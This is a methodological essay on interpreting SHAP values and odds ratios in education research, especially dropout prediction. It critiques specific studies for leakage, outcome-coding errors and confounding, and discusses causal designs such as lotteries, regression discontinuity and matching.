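The income-only and band-only models are an extreme case, but SHAP rankings also differ between ordinary models of the same data. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models on 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a British health database, to identify those who had had a heart attack. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression, a boosted tree ensemble (LightGBM) and a support vector machine, all using the same ten predictors, most of them correlated.

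The four models were about equally accurate, but body mass index ranked third in LightGBM, seventh in the support vector machine and last, at tenth, in the other two. The paper also reports that all four agreed on the three most important predictors, which can't be quite right, because body mass index was in the top three only in LightGBM.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with a survey of 500 airline passengers, half of them satisfied, using 22 predictors. These are some of the SHAP ranks:

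| Predictor | LightGBM | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflight wifi | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Travel class | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Type of travel | 2 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Seat comfort | 16 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 85% | 84% | 86% |

An airline that used LightGBM would keep its seats, while one that used logistic regression might replace them. The six-point difference in accuracy doesn't show which model to trust, because it could easily be chance in a test set of only 100 passengers.

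Salih and colleagues recommend two of their own tools. The first repeatedly removes the top-ranked predictor and refits the model, then scores how much the order of the other predictors changes. A lower score means a more stable ranking. LightGBM had the lowest score, 0.231, and the decision tree had the highest, 0.445. The second uses the same procedure to reorder the ranking. In the LightGBM model, it moved inflight entertainment from last place to ninth and ease of online booking from fifteenth to fifth.

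The study shows that rankings can change a lot, but not how much of this is due to correlation. Different models really do use different predictors, and with so few passengers, the rankings might also change if the researchers refitted the same model on another sample. To separate these causes, they would have needed to refit each model on many resamples.

The paper also advises readers to focus on the order of the predictors, not the size of the SHAP values. This seems a mistake, because the order is what changed. In the heart-attack data, five of the decision tree's ten predictors had SHAP values close to zero, so their order meant almost nothing, which a chart of the values would at least show. It's safer to refit the model on resampled data, report each predictor's range of mean absolute SHAP values, and avoid ranking predictors whose ranges overlap.

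### Grouping or dropping correlated predictors

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated predictors as one predictor. In the district, income and band then get 10 points together in both models and both versions of SHAP, and the software no longer creates a low-income student in the wrong band.

There are two ways to compute a SHAP value for a group of correlated predictors. Aas and colleagues measure the correlation between every pair of predictors, cluster the strongly correlated ones, and add up the SHAP values within each cluster. *groupShapley* (2021) instead treats each group as a single player, like the columns of a split category. The second method seems better when predictors interact, as the 13.3 points for poverty and the free-meals flag suggest. It is also much faster when there are few groups, because 12 groups have only 4,096 subsets to consider, while 28 predictors have about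 268 million.

Summing SHAP values within groups of predictors does not always make the conditional and interventional versions agree. Aas and colleagues clustered the 28 predictors in an XGBoost model of mortgage default into 12 groups and summed the values within each. For one customer, their conditional method found that one group raised the predicted risk of default more than any other, while interventional SHAP found that the same group lowered it the most. This may be partly because the interventional values were still based on impossible combinations of predictor values within each group.

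Grouping makes the explanation less detailed. A counselor would see that "academic progress" raised a student's risk, but not whether the trouble was failed courses or low grades. The analyst also has to choose the groups, and a group with ten predictors will often rank above a group with two just because it contains more. In a chart that compares "home" with "school", either can rank higher depending on which predictors the analyst puts in each.

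Dropping one of two correlated predictors is even easier, and the analyst can measure any loss of accuracy by testing the models with and without the dropped predictor on new students. The choice of which predictor to drop matters. Romero and colleagues kept the second-semester results, which is fine for studying dropout, but a university using their model to warn students would have to wait until the end of the second semester.

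### Estimating conditional SHAP values

To compute the conditional version, an analyst has to estimate how every group of unknown predictors depends on the known ones. The *shapr* package, available in R and Python, offers two kinds of method. One generates plausible values for the unknown predictors and averages the model's predictions over them. The other fits a separate regression that predicts the model's output from the known predictors alone.

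Aas and colleagues' empirical method, which is of the first kind, fills in the unknown values for a student with 12 absences by giving more weight to students in the training data who have a similar number of absences. This works well when only a few predictors are known. When many are known, hardly any students are similar in all of them, so Aas and colleagues instead assume that the predictors follow a bell-shaped distribution. Their most accurate method in the test with ten predictors used the empirical approach when up to three predictors were known and the bell-shaped distribution when more were known.

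SHAP values that account for correlation between predictors take longer to compute, though computing time has come down. Jullum and colleagues report that a better way of sampling the groups of known predictors needs only 5% to 50% as many groups for the same accuracy. Modeling how the predictors depend on each other is harder. School data are full of categories such as course, language and type of school, which don't follow a bell curve, and a poor estimate of the dependence leads to poor SHAP values. The analyst also has to explain to readers why the chart shows a bar for a predictor the model doesn't use.

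### Accumulated local effects

For a question about all students, an analyst can use an average marginal effect instead of SHAP values. It isn't ideal when predictors are correlated, because it also changes one predictor and leaves the rest alone. If the analyst sets every student's absences to 20 days, the data will include students who missed 20 days and still passed everything with top marks.

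An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot avoids most of this by making only small changes:

1. Divide the students into intervals by the predictor, for example 0–5, 5–10 and 10–20 days absent.
2. For each student in an interval, predict the risk at its lower end and at its upper end, leaving the rest of the record alone.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add the averages up from left to right to draw a curve.

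If the average differences are 1, 2 and 6 points, the curve has risen 1 point by 5 days, 3 points by 10 days and 9 points by 20 days. A student with 3 absences is never assigned 20, so the model mostly predicts for students like those in its training data.

*The Dependency Divide* (Fahim, Ankona and colleagues, 2026) used ALE plots alongside SHAP values to study satisfaction with digital learning among 396 students at a university in Bangladesh. Two of the predictors, total hours a day on a device and hours on a device for education, are bound to be correlated because the first includes the second. The study combined the SHAP rankings from several rounds of fitting and testing so that the final ranking did not depend on one fit, then drew ALE plots for age and the two measures of device time.

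They used the plots to choose which relationships to test, not as evidence in themselves. One test, for an interaction between educational device time and internet reliability, gave a p-value of 0.028. Data from the same students was used both to help choose the test and to run it, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests.

ALE plots need a lot of data. The models in Bangladesh used 340 students, so with ten intervals, each step would be an average over about 34 students. The method also works best with numeric predictors, because a yes/no predictor such as the poverty band has no small steps, and switching it creates the same impossible students as before. The curve doesn't describe any one student. The rise between 10 and 20 days comes from students who already miss that much class, and a student who is rarely absent might respond differently.

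## Checking odds ratios and SHAP values against each other and the data

An analyst with both odds ratios and SHAP values for the same students can check them against each other. The two usually rank the predictors differently, and some of that difference is not a problem.

### Why the rankings differ for one logistic regression

The rankings can differ even when both come from a single logistic regression. Suppose a share *p* of students have some characteristic, such as unpaid tuition, and its coefficient is β, the logarithm of its odds ratio. By the SHAP formula for logistic regression, each of these students has a SHAP value of β(1 − *p*), and everyone else has −β*p*. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore

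$$p\,|\beta|(1-p) + (1-p)\,|\beta|\,p = 2p(1-p)\,|\beta|$$

The odds ratio depends only on β, while the mean absolute SHAP value also depends on how common the characteristic is.

| Odds ratio | Share of students | Mean absolute SHAP value (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 5.9 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 1.8 | 50% | 0.29 |
| 5.9 | 1% | 0.04 |

Tuition debt at Portalegre has an odds ratio of about 5.9. In a SHAP ranking, a debt effect of that size would come close to a characteristic with an odds ratio of 1.8 if 10% of students were in debt and half had the other characteristic. If only 1% were in debt, debt would rank far below the other characteristic. A bursar deciding how to treat students in debt needs the odds ratio, because it compares them with students who are not in debt. The SHAP ranking is more useful for describing what separates students across the whole university.

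For a numeric predictor in a logistic regression, the mean absolute SHAP value is |β| times the average distance of students' values from the mean. An analyst can calculate this and compare it with the mean absolute SHAP value from an XGBoost model, which is also in log-odds. Any large gap must come from a mistake or from how the models handle curved effects, interactions or correlated predictors.

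*$\phi$-Table* (2025) summarizes a random forest with both SHAP values and linear coefficients. It picks the predictors with the largest SHAP values, fits a linear model to the forest's predictions using only those predictors, and reports each coefficient with a confidence interval. In seven datasets, the predictors with the largest SHAP values were often not those with the largest coefficients, for example in data on air quality and California house prices. The intervals show how well the linear model describes the forest, so they don't measure uncertainty about a predictor's effect on the outcome.

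### A dropout study from Bangladesh

*A hybrid framework of statistical, machine learning, and explainable AI methods* (Khatun, Mim and colleagues, 2025) reports both odds ratios and SHAP values for school dropout in Bangladesh, in enough detail to check one against the other. The data came from a 2019 household survey by the country's statistics bureau, supported by UNICEF. After cleaning, the data covered 38,213 people aged 6 to 24, about 19% of whom were not attending school that year.

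The researchers started with ten predictors: age, sex, household wealth, ethnicity, mother's education, father's education, administrative division, urban or rural home, and two schooling variables, "completed grade" and "last education grade". They estimated the odds ratios with a logistic regression, then trained a random forest and an XGBoost model repeatedly, each time holding out a different tenth of the data for testing. XGBoost classified 94.4% of the held-out cases correctly and the random forest 90.9%.

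The paper explains the XGBoost model with SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of one case. It recommends personalized teaching, programs for parents, investment in weaker regions and financial support for poor families.

### Which outcome is coded 1?

In the paper's statistical methods section, 1 means that a child is not attending school, and the researchers state that they used this coding throughout. But in their table of encodings, 1 means that the child is attending. The odds ratios show which coding the researchers used.

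| Predictor and odds ratio | If 1 means not attending | If 1 means attending |
|---|---|---|
| Age, 0.68 per year | Older children are less likely to be out of school | Older children are less likely to be in school |
| Father's education, 1.23 per level | Children of educated fathers are more likely to be out of school | They are more likely to be in school |
| Wealth, 1.09 per fifth of households | Richer children are more likely to be out of school | They are more likely to be in school |
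| Completed grade, 0.0035 | Completing a grade almost rules out being out of school | Completing a grade almost rules out being in school |

The first three rows make sense only if 1 means attending. The paper's charts also show that those out of school are older and poorer. The SHAP base value of +1.755 in log-odds also suggests that 1 means attending, since it fits an outcome that most people have. If 1 meant not attending, the base value would almost certainly be negative, because the log-odds of 19% are about −1.5.

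The odds ratio for age is 0.68, which inverts to 1.47, so each extra year raises the odds of being out of school by 47%. A ministry that followed the text would instead read 0.68 as a 32% fall in those odds, and might direct its help to the youngest children.

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because the wrong coding gives the more plausible interpretation. An official could easily conclude from it that children who complete their grades stay in school.

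Because of the coding, the 98.4% recall that the paper reports for XGBoost is also the share of attending students the model classifies correctly, though a reader would naturally take it as the share of dropouts it finds. In the published test results, XGBoost missed 174 of the 759 people who were out of school, or 23%. The random forest missed 171, but it wrongly flagged 200 attending students as out of school, compared with 52 for XGBoost.

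"Dropout" is also a loose name for this outcome. Amaro's *Toward achieving inclusive and equitable quality education for all*, UNICEF's manual for analyzing these surveys, defines the dropout rate as the share of children attending a grade one year who are no longer in school the next. Khatun and colleagues count everyone aged 6 to 24 who is not attending, which would include a 24-year-old who has finished a master's degree.

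Their 19% is also not a national estimate, because they did not apply the survey's sampling weights. In the full survey file, which covers ages 3 to 24, 30% of the people with an answer were not attending, according to IHSN's *Multiple Indicator Cluster Survey 2019, Round 6* (2022), an entry in an international catalog of household surveys. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and it gives the size of its dataset before cleaning as 48,412 in one place and 71,531 in another.

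### A predictor that records the outcome

If 1 means attending, the odds ratio of 0.0035 for "completed grade" means that the odds of being in school are about 290 times lower for people who completed their grade than for those who did not. Finishing a grade could not plausibly have an effect that large, or in that direction.

The survey's wording may explain this. Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics' *MICS 6* (2019) first asks for the highest grade a person has attended, then whether the person completed that grade. The answer is no for a girl halfway through grade 6, and yes for her brother who left school after finishing grade 8. Most people with a yes are therefore people whose schooling has ended.

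The *EDGRADECOMP* page of IPUMS, an archive that harmonizes such surveys, also describes the variable as completion of the highest grade attended. *Interviewer instructions*, written for another household survey, likewise states that a child in grade 5 "has not yet completed grade 5".

This is leakage, and very probably the main reason for the model's high accuracy, although only a refit without the predictor could show how much the accuracy depends on it. People who left school partway through a grade would also answer no, just like current students, so the model may mainly miss those who dropped out in the ordinary sense.

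The SHAP values agree with the odds ratio. For a 21-year-old out of school, having completed a grade has a SHAP value of −5.46, which divides the odds of attending by about 235. For a nine-year-old in school, not having completed a grade has a SHAP value of +0.74. Both models learned from the same answers, so their agreement is not evidence that the predictor is sound.

Khatun and colleagues noticed the odd direction but explained it as a fact about the students. They attributed the nine-year-old's +0.74 to "positive interactions with other factors". For a 17-year-old boy whose last grade was grade 2, they concluded that completing it seems to have been a stopping point. They acknowledged that completing a grade is generally a good sign. If policy-makers took the result as advice, it would imply that schools could keep students in school by preventing them from finishing the year.

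The other schooling predictor, "last education grade", has a similar problem. The paper describes it as the highest grade completed, but IHSN labels it in the survey file as the grade a person attended in the previous school year. It is blank for anyone not in school that year. Khatun and colleagues filled blanks in categorical predictors with the most common value, and in the full file the most common grades are 1 and 2, with almost equal counts.

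The 21-year-old and the 17-year-old both have grade 2. The paper interprets this as a sign of delayed progress or disengagement, but a 21-year-old who attended grade 2 the year before would be very unusual. The 2 may have replaced a blank. If so, the model can use the combination of adult age and grade 2 as a sign that the person was already out of school the year before. An analyst could check this by counting how many of the older people in grade 2 had a blank in the original file.

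The survey has the data for a sounder design, in which an analyst could keep only people who attended school in the previous year and predict whether they are attending this year. Everyone in that sample would have a real value for last year's grade, known before the outcome, so the variable would become a legitimate predictor. This design would also match UNICEF's definition of dropout.

Cross-validation does not catch this kind of leakage. Khatun and colleagues selected their predictors separately in each round, using only the training data. But the test cases also contain the answers to the question about completed grades, so the model does just as well on them.

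Leakage is easiest to spot when the results are perfect. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (Paz, 2025) reports an initial AUC of 1.00 for predicting dropout among 1,343 civil engineering students in Argentina. The predictors were supposed to cover only the first three semesters, but an audit found one that recorded whether a student was still enrolled later and another that recorded whether the student had graduated. None of the students still enrolled had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the others.

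Without those two predictors, the AUC was 0.978. The most important remaining predictor was the date of the student's last activity, which was three times as important as the next one, the date of last re-enrollment. If the university's system kept updating these dates after the third semester, they also indicate who left. The dates are as suspect as the hold date in the Moroccan pipeline, but Paz's discussion does not mention them and names early grades and failed courses as the leading predictors.

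### Which predictors to keep

Khatun and colleagues kept a predictor if at least two of three methods selected it: a p-value below 0.05 in the logistic regression, a place in the top ten by SHAP value, and a place in the top ten by the random forest's importance score. They kept mother's education, although it was not statistically significant (p = 0.53), because it ranked higher in both tree ensembles and earlier research links it to dropout. They dropped ethnicity, although it was significant (odds ratio 1.41, p ≈ 0.01), because its importance was very low.

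The ranking formulas help explain these choices. The table gives estimates of each predictor's mean absolute SHAP value in the logistic regression, assuming that half of the sample is male and that ages differ from the mean by four years on average.

| Predictor | Odds ratio for attending | Estimated mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Age, per year | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Male | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Minority ethnic group | 1.41 | 0.02 |
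| Mother's education, per level | 1.02 | Below 0.03 |

Age and sex have similar odds ratios, but age matters about ten times as much across the sample because people's ages differ by many years. Ethnicity has a tiny SHAP value mainly because few people belong to a minority. The width of ethnicity's confidence interval suggests that minorities make up roughly 3% of the sample.

A ministry responsible for minority children would not want to lose this predictor just because the group is small. It would also need to know the direction of the association. With attending coded 1, minority children are more likely to be in school than similar Bengali children, while the paper's uncorrected bar charts show them slightly more likely to be out. An analyst can leave ethnicity out of a model but should keep it in the data, so that someone can compare the model's errors across groups.

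The two models give different results for mother's education. Moving from the lowest of its four levels to the highest changes the log-odds of attending by only 0.06 in the logistic regression, but having a mother with the highest level adds 0.62 for the nine-year-old in the XGBoost model. Mother's education might matter for young children but not for adults, in which case a single odds ratio would understate its effect on children by averaging across ages. XGBoost might also be fitting noise, since Khatun and colleagues added each tree's output in full instead of the usual fraction. A table of actual attendance by age group and mother's education would help to distinguish these explanations.

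Keeping a predictor because of earlier research is reasonable, as long as the report doesn't present the predictor's inclusion in the model as new evidence for that research. The paper's results for mothers don't fully support its advice to involve less-educated parents.

It is unclear which predictors the final model includes. The researchers say they excluded urban or rural home, yet it has a SHAP value of −0.49 for the 21-year-old. They may have calculated SHAP values for a different version of the model from the one they describe.

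### A checklist before reporting either summary

The order matters, because a mistake in an early step makes the later ones meaningless.

1. Confirm what the outcome coded 1 means. Count the cases in each class, then find a predictor whose direction is beyond doubt, such as age in Bangladesh, and see whether its odds ratio and SHAP values fit. The coding also affects software settings. Khatun and colleagues set XGBoost's class weight to 1 to balance the two classes, but 1 is the default and changes nothing. With attending coded 1, giving more weight to those out of school would take a value below 1.

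2. Write down when each predictor's value became known. Paz (2025), in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics*, recommends fixing one observation date, using only information available by then, and measuring the outcome afterward. Running totals, such as credits earned or semesters completed, are a common way to break this rule because the system keeps updating them. The analyst should read the questionnaire or ask the registrar what a variable means, since a column called "completed grade" gives little warning.

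3. Compare the model's accuracy with the base rate, meaning the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. In Bangladesh, predicting that everyone attends is right 81% of the time, so 94.4% is a real improvement but a smaller one than it sounds. The share of dropouts found and the number of false alarms matter more to a school.

Published scores can also need checking. XGBoost's AUC of 0.877 equals the average of the shares of attenders and non-attenders it classified correctly (98.4% and 77.1%), and the random forest's AUC of 0.857 equals the same average for that model. This suggests that the researchers calculated the AUC from yes/no predictions instead of probabilities, which usually understates it.

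4. Refit the model with other random seeds and on other samples of students, and see which parts of the ranking survive. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) trained models with 20 seeds and compared the SHAP rankings of their 47 predictors. Over the whole list, a linear model's rankings were the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between seeds, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles. Much of the tree ensembles' instability came from predictors that hardly mattered. Their top five were fairly stable, with an average overlap of 0.76 to 0.80, where 1 means the same five predictors every time. A neural network's overlap was only 0.38.

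SHAP rankings are less reliable for correlated predictors. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared 50 models of the same breast cancer data. For four pairs of tumor measurements with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, the SHAP order reversed between 28% and 48% of the time, where 50% would mean the order was random.

Changing the seed doesn't change an XGBoost model unless training randomly samples cases or predictors, so the analyst should also resample the data. In a household survey, the analyst should resample whole households or neighborhoods, because siblings share the same wealth and parents. A university can hold out whole entry cohorts, as Paz did.

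5. Remove the top predictor, along with anything that nearly duplicates it, and refit. A large fall in accuracy does not prove leakage, because a legitimate predictor can also be strong, but it shows how much the model depends on that one column. If accuracy in Bangladesh fell close to 81% without the two schooling predictors, the model would have little to offer a school that wants to identify students before they leave. The analyst should then recalculate the odds ratios and SHAP values, since both can change for the predictors that remain.

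6. Compare the leading predictors across different kinds of model that are about equally accurate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports that, in 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs of models that gave the same prediction differed on at least one of their top three predictors, and 8% had none in common. Disagreement is a reason to report a range of rankings. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every model trained on a leaking predictor will tend to rank it first.

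## From what a model uses to what a policy could change

A model can pass every check in that list and still be a poor guide to policy. When an analyst reports that absence is the leading predictor of dropout, an official could take this in three ways:

- The model relies on absence, so its predictions change when a student's attendance record changes.
- Absence is associated with dropout, so students who are often absent drop out at a higher rate.
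- Reducing absence would reduce dropout.

Odds ratios and SHAP values describe what the model relies on. If the model also predicts well for new students, they are some evidence that those factors are associated with the outcome. They don't show why absent students drop out, so they can't establish whether reducing absence would lower dropout.

### Absence and trouble at home

Suppose 200 of a school's 1,000 students have serious trouble at home, such as a parent's illness, that the school doesn't record. The trouble makes students miss class and also makes them leave school. Missing class has no effect of its own on whether they leave.

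| Students | Number | Drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble at home, often absent | 160 | 64 (40%) |
| Trouble at home, regular attendance | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| No trouble, often absent | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| No trouble, regular attendance | 720 | 36 (5%) |

Overall, 28% of the often absent students drop out, compared with 7% of the rest. A model with absence as its only predictor gives an odds ratio of 5.4 and a SHAP value of +16 percentage points for being often absent. It would predict next year's dropouts just as well. If every student attended regularly, the model would predict 68 dropouts. But if the school got everyone to attend by texting parents every morning, 120 students would still drop out, because the texts don't change anything at home.

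If the school recorded trouble at home, the analyst could add it to the model, and the odds ratio for absence would fall to 1. The analyst can't detect that such a cause is missing by testing the model on new students.

Confounding can also make a helpful program look harmful. In *The Facts Behind the Prophecy*, Talamás-Carvajal, Ceballos and Hilliger (2025) studied students at a private university in Latin America that requires struggling students to join an academic support program. Students in the program dropped out at about three times the rate of the others (13.73% versus 4.48%). The researchers suggest that the gap reflects the students' risk before they joined, which seems right.

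Both rates are probably too low, since the published rate for all students is 22.39%. The study seems to have divided the number of dropouts in its test set by the number of students in its training set, which is four times as large. The actual rates would then be about 55% and 18%, with the same ratio between them.

### How often researchers make the leap

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They found that 42.5% treated the explanations as facts about the world, for example by saying that a variable with positive SHAP values has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. Among the 56 papers in leading journals, the share was 16.1%, which implies about 54% in the rest.

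To find out how far such readings can be trusted, they simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, using formulas they had written themselves. The datasets varied in the number of predictors, how strongly they were correlated, and how many curved effects and interactions the formula contained. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of model, kept the most accurate, and scored its SHAP values in two ways:

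- For direction, they changed one predictor at a time and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome.
- For importance, they compared the model's SHAP ranking with the ranking they got by applying SHAP to the true formula. A score of 1 means identical rankings.

SHAP did well on average on both tests, and better than LIME on direction. But in the worst datasets its importance score fell to about 0.5, and a researcher with real data could not detect this because the true formula would be unknown. Each five-point gain in a model's accuracy went with a rise of about 0.10 in the direction score, but accurate models could still have misleading SHAP values. Correlation between predictors was the main cause of these problems, while curved effects and interactions mattered less.

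The most useful result is that SHAP rankings were closer to the truth when models of similar accuracy agreed on them. For each dataset, the researchers took ten models whose accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. In one dataset with 20 predictors, the same predictor ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. The correlation between agreement among the ten SHAP rankings and the importance score was 0.79. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging importance (0.09). Neither kind of agreement helped much in judging direction (0.33 and 0.34).

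These results support the checklist's advice to compare equally accurate models. But the 0.79 makes agreement look more reassuring than it is, because the outcomes in these simulations depended only on the recorded predictors and random noise, with no hidden cause like trouble at home. In the school above, every accurate model would rely on absence, and using any of them to predict the effect of the text messages would give the wrong answer.

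Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use SHAP to propose hypotheses and use other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with a causal forest, a method described below.

### Can SHAP importance show that a program works?

Tertulino and Alencar (2025), in *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance*, trained a random forest to predict whether a student scores above or below average in Portuguese and mathematics. They used 6.5 million records from the 2023 round of SAEB, Brazil's national school assessment, and 17 predictors for students, teachers, schools and principals. The school's socioeconomic level was one of the strongest predictors by SHAP value.

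The authors caution that the model finds associations, not causes. They still suggest that if Brazil introduced a national teacher training program, a rise in the SHAP importance of teacher-related predictors in later rounds could show that the program was effective.

A simple case shows why this wouldn't work. Suppose 60% of students with a trained teacher reach a fixed standard, compared with 50% of the others, and the training causes the whole difference. As the program expands, the mean absolute SHAP value of teacher training, in percentage points, follows the formula for yes/no predictors in the last section.

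| Students with a trained teacher | Students reaching the standard | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 55% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 60% | 0 |

Results improve at every step as more teachers are trained, but the SHAP importance of training rises and then falls to zero. This is because SHAP values measure differences between students, and once every teacher is trained, students no longer differ in whether their teacher is trained.

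Importance can also rise when the training has no effect. Suppose the training changes no student's result and half of all students reach the standard, but schools with stronger students are quicker to send their teachers on the course. If students of trained teachers therefore always do 10 points better, expanding the program from 10% to 50% of students raises the SHAP value from 1.8 to 5.0, as in the table, while the share of students reaching the standard stays at half.

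Another problem is that the SAEB model defines success as scoring above that year's average, so a program that raised every student's score by the same amount would not change which students count as successful. To evaluate the program, the ministry should compare scores on a fixed scale between schools that started early and similar schools that started later, preferably choosing the early schools at random.

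The advice on spending has a similar weakness. Tertulino and Alencar recommend sending more qualified teachers and infrastructure to schools with a low socioeconomic level. That may well be good policy, but they explain that the socioeconomic indicator only averages students' answers about their parents' education and their possessions at home. It doesn't cover a school's buildings or equipment, so its high ranking is not evidence that better buildings would raise scores.

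The accuracy of the model also needs checking. The forest classified 90.2% of the test students correctly, compared with 62% to 64% for three boosting programs. The authors attribute the gap mainly to the boosting programs' default settings, but duplicate records could also explain it. They joined the student file to the teacher file by class, so a student with two teachers in the file could appear twice, once in the training data and once in the test data. A deep forest can memorize such copies far better than shallow boosted trees. Counting the unique students would show whether there are duplicates.

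### The matched comparison at Portalegre

To estimate the effect of scholarships, Romero and colleagues used propensity score matching, which works in three steps:

1. Estimate each student's chance of holding a scholarship from the rest of the record, here with a logistic regression. This chance is the propensity score.
2. Group students with similar scores, so that each group contains holders and non-holders who had about the same chance.
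3. Check that the holders and non-holders now have similar records, and compare their dropout rates.

The method assumes that the record contains every common cause of holding a scholarship and dropping out. Romero and colleagues ran the check in the third step and reported good balance. The averages of nearly all the variables differed between the matched groups by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

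The problem is that the variables include not only admission grades and parents' occupations, which come before the award, but also the courses students took and their grades across semesters. If students receive scholarships when they enroll, those grades come afterward. Adjusting for them could leave out part of the scholarship's benefit, as adjusting for tuition debt does, because a scholarship might raise grades by giving students time to study instead of working.

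If nothing else affected grades, this would merely make the estimate too small. But adjusting for a result of the award can also make the award appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a university gives scholarships by lottery, and half of its students are motivated. With or without a scholarship, 10% of motivated students drop out, compared with 50% of the others. All the motivated students pass their first year, but the others pass only if they have a scholarship.

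Among the students who pass, the scholarship holders include both motivated and unmotivated students, so 30% of them drop out. The non-holders who pass are all motivated, so only 10% of them drop out. An analyst who compares students with the same results would conclude that scholarships raise the risk of dropping out by 20 percentage points, when they don't change it.

It is therefore hard to tell whether the Portalegre estimate is too high or too low. Adjusting for later grades probably makes it too low, and missing information on family expectations may make it too high. The published effect comes from a model that was fitted to the matched data and adjusts for second-semester grades again. The paper also calls the students who dropped out the "treatment group", although the treatment is the scholarship. This may be a wording mistake, but if the software used that definition, it balanced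 dropouts against graduates, which does not make scholarship holders comparable with other students.

A better analysis would match students only on what the university knew before the award. It would still depend on the university having recorded everything that affected both who received the award and the students' outcomes.

### Lotteries and cut-offs

An experiment doesn't need that assumption. If a university chooses scholarship holders at random, the two groups differ only by chance, in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics. Romero and colleagues object that it would be unethical to deny scholarships at random to students who qualify. That is a fair objection when there is money for everyone, but otherwise the university has to refuse some qualified students anyway, and a lottery among them is arguably as fair as any other rule.

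Experiments also assume that the students in one group don't affect those in the other, which is doubtful if scholarship holders share books with friends in the other group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dropout from 30% to 25%, a university would need about 1,250 students in each group.

New York City assigns some high school places by lottery and others by cut-offs, and *Breaking Ties* (2021) uses both to estimate the effects of schools. In an ordinary regression, attending a high school without a letter grade from the city was strongly and negatively associated with graduation. The association disappeared when the analysis used only the differences in attendance that came from lotteries and cut-offs. The students at these schools were probably less likely to graduate to begin with.

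A cut-off helps because students just above and just below it are nearly alike. Romero and colleagues recommend that future work compare these students, a design called regression discontinuity. Li, Mattei and Mealli (2015), in *Evaluating the Causal Effect of University Grants on Student Dropout*, had already applied it to first-year students at two Italian universities. Students who met the grade requirements could get a grant if a measure of family income and assets, adjusted for family size, was below about €15,000. The grant covered tuition, meals and housing, and paid around €3,000.

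Not every eligible student applied, so the difference in dropout between eligible and ineligible students was smaller than the effect of receiving the grant. As an invented example, suppose that 27% of students just below the threshold and 30% of those just above it drop out, and that 60% of eligible students receive the grant. The three-point difference must come from that 60%, so the grant lowered their risk of dropping out by 3/0.6 = 5 percentage points.

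This calculation requires three assumptions:

- Near the threshold, the side a student falls on is as good as random. It would not be if families could adjust their declared income to qualify.
- One student's eligibility does not affect another's outcome.
- Eligibility affects dropout only through the grant. If eligible students also got free tutoring, the estimate would credit the grant with the effect of both.

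Li and colleagues found evidence that the grants kept students from low-income families enrolled. The effect differed between students who would apply whether or not they were eligible and those who would apply only if eligible. This result is more credible than the one from Portalegre because it doesn't depend on a complete record of each student. But it applies only to students near the eligibility threshold, and grants might have a larger or smaller effect on very poor students.

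### Wisconsin's early warning system

Researchers can also test whether giving schools predictions improves results. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 predictors to estimate middle school students' chances of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on over 200,000 students.

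The predictions were good. Nearly 97% of the students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labeled high-risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of the cut-offs between risk categories, who had almost the same predicted risk but different labels. The higher-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5% (presumably percentage points), with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The system may have helped, but it may also have had no effect. The result was similar for schools that used the system often.

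One possible reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score and didn't systematically collect data on how schools responded. The design also measures only the effect of the label on students near a cut-off. If a counselor helped everyone with a fairly high score, whatever the label, the comparison would miss that help.

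Randomized trials of other early warning systems have had modest results. The largest that Perdomo and colleagues describe covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, with about half of the schools chosen at random to use a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the number of suspended students and the share with low grade averages didn't change. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that these systems also reduce course failure. A similar two-year trial in 41 schools had much the same results. Neither trial followed students long enough to establish whether the systems affect graduation.

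Perdomo and colleagues also found that Wisconsin students at the same school had fairly similar chances of graduating, whatever their test scores, race or gender, and that five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They argue that choosing students by school and district data alone would have raised graduation at least as much as the individual scores did. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site, that this would also be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

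The argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. It would be weaker for a program aimed at one problem, such as unpaid fees, because school averages don't show which students have that problem. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places very different from Wisconsin, such as New York City.

### Using SHAP to decide what to test

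The best defense of SHAP in policy work is that it isn't meant to estimate effects. A ministry has to decide where to look first and which programs to test, and ranking predictors by SHAP value may be better than guessing.

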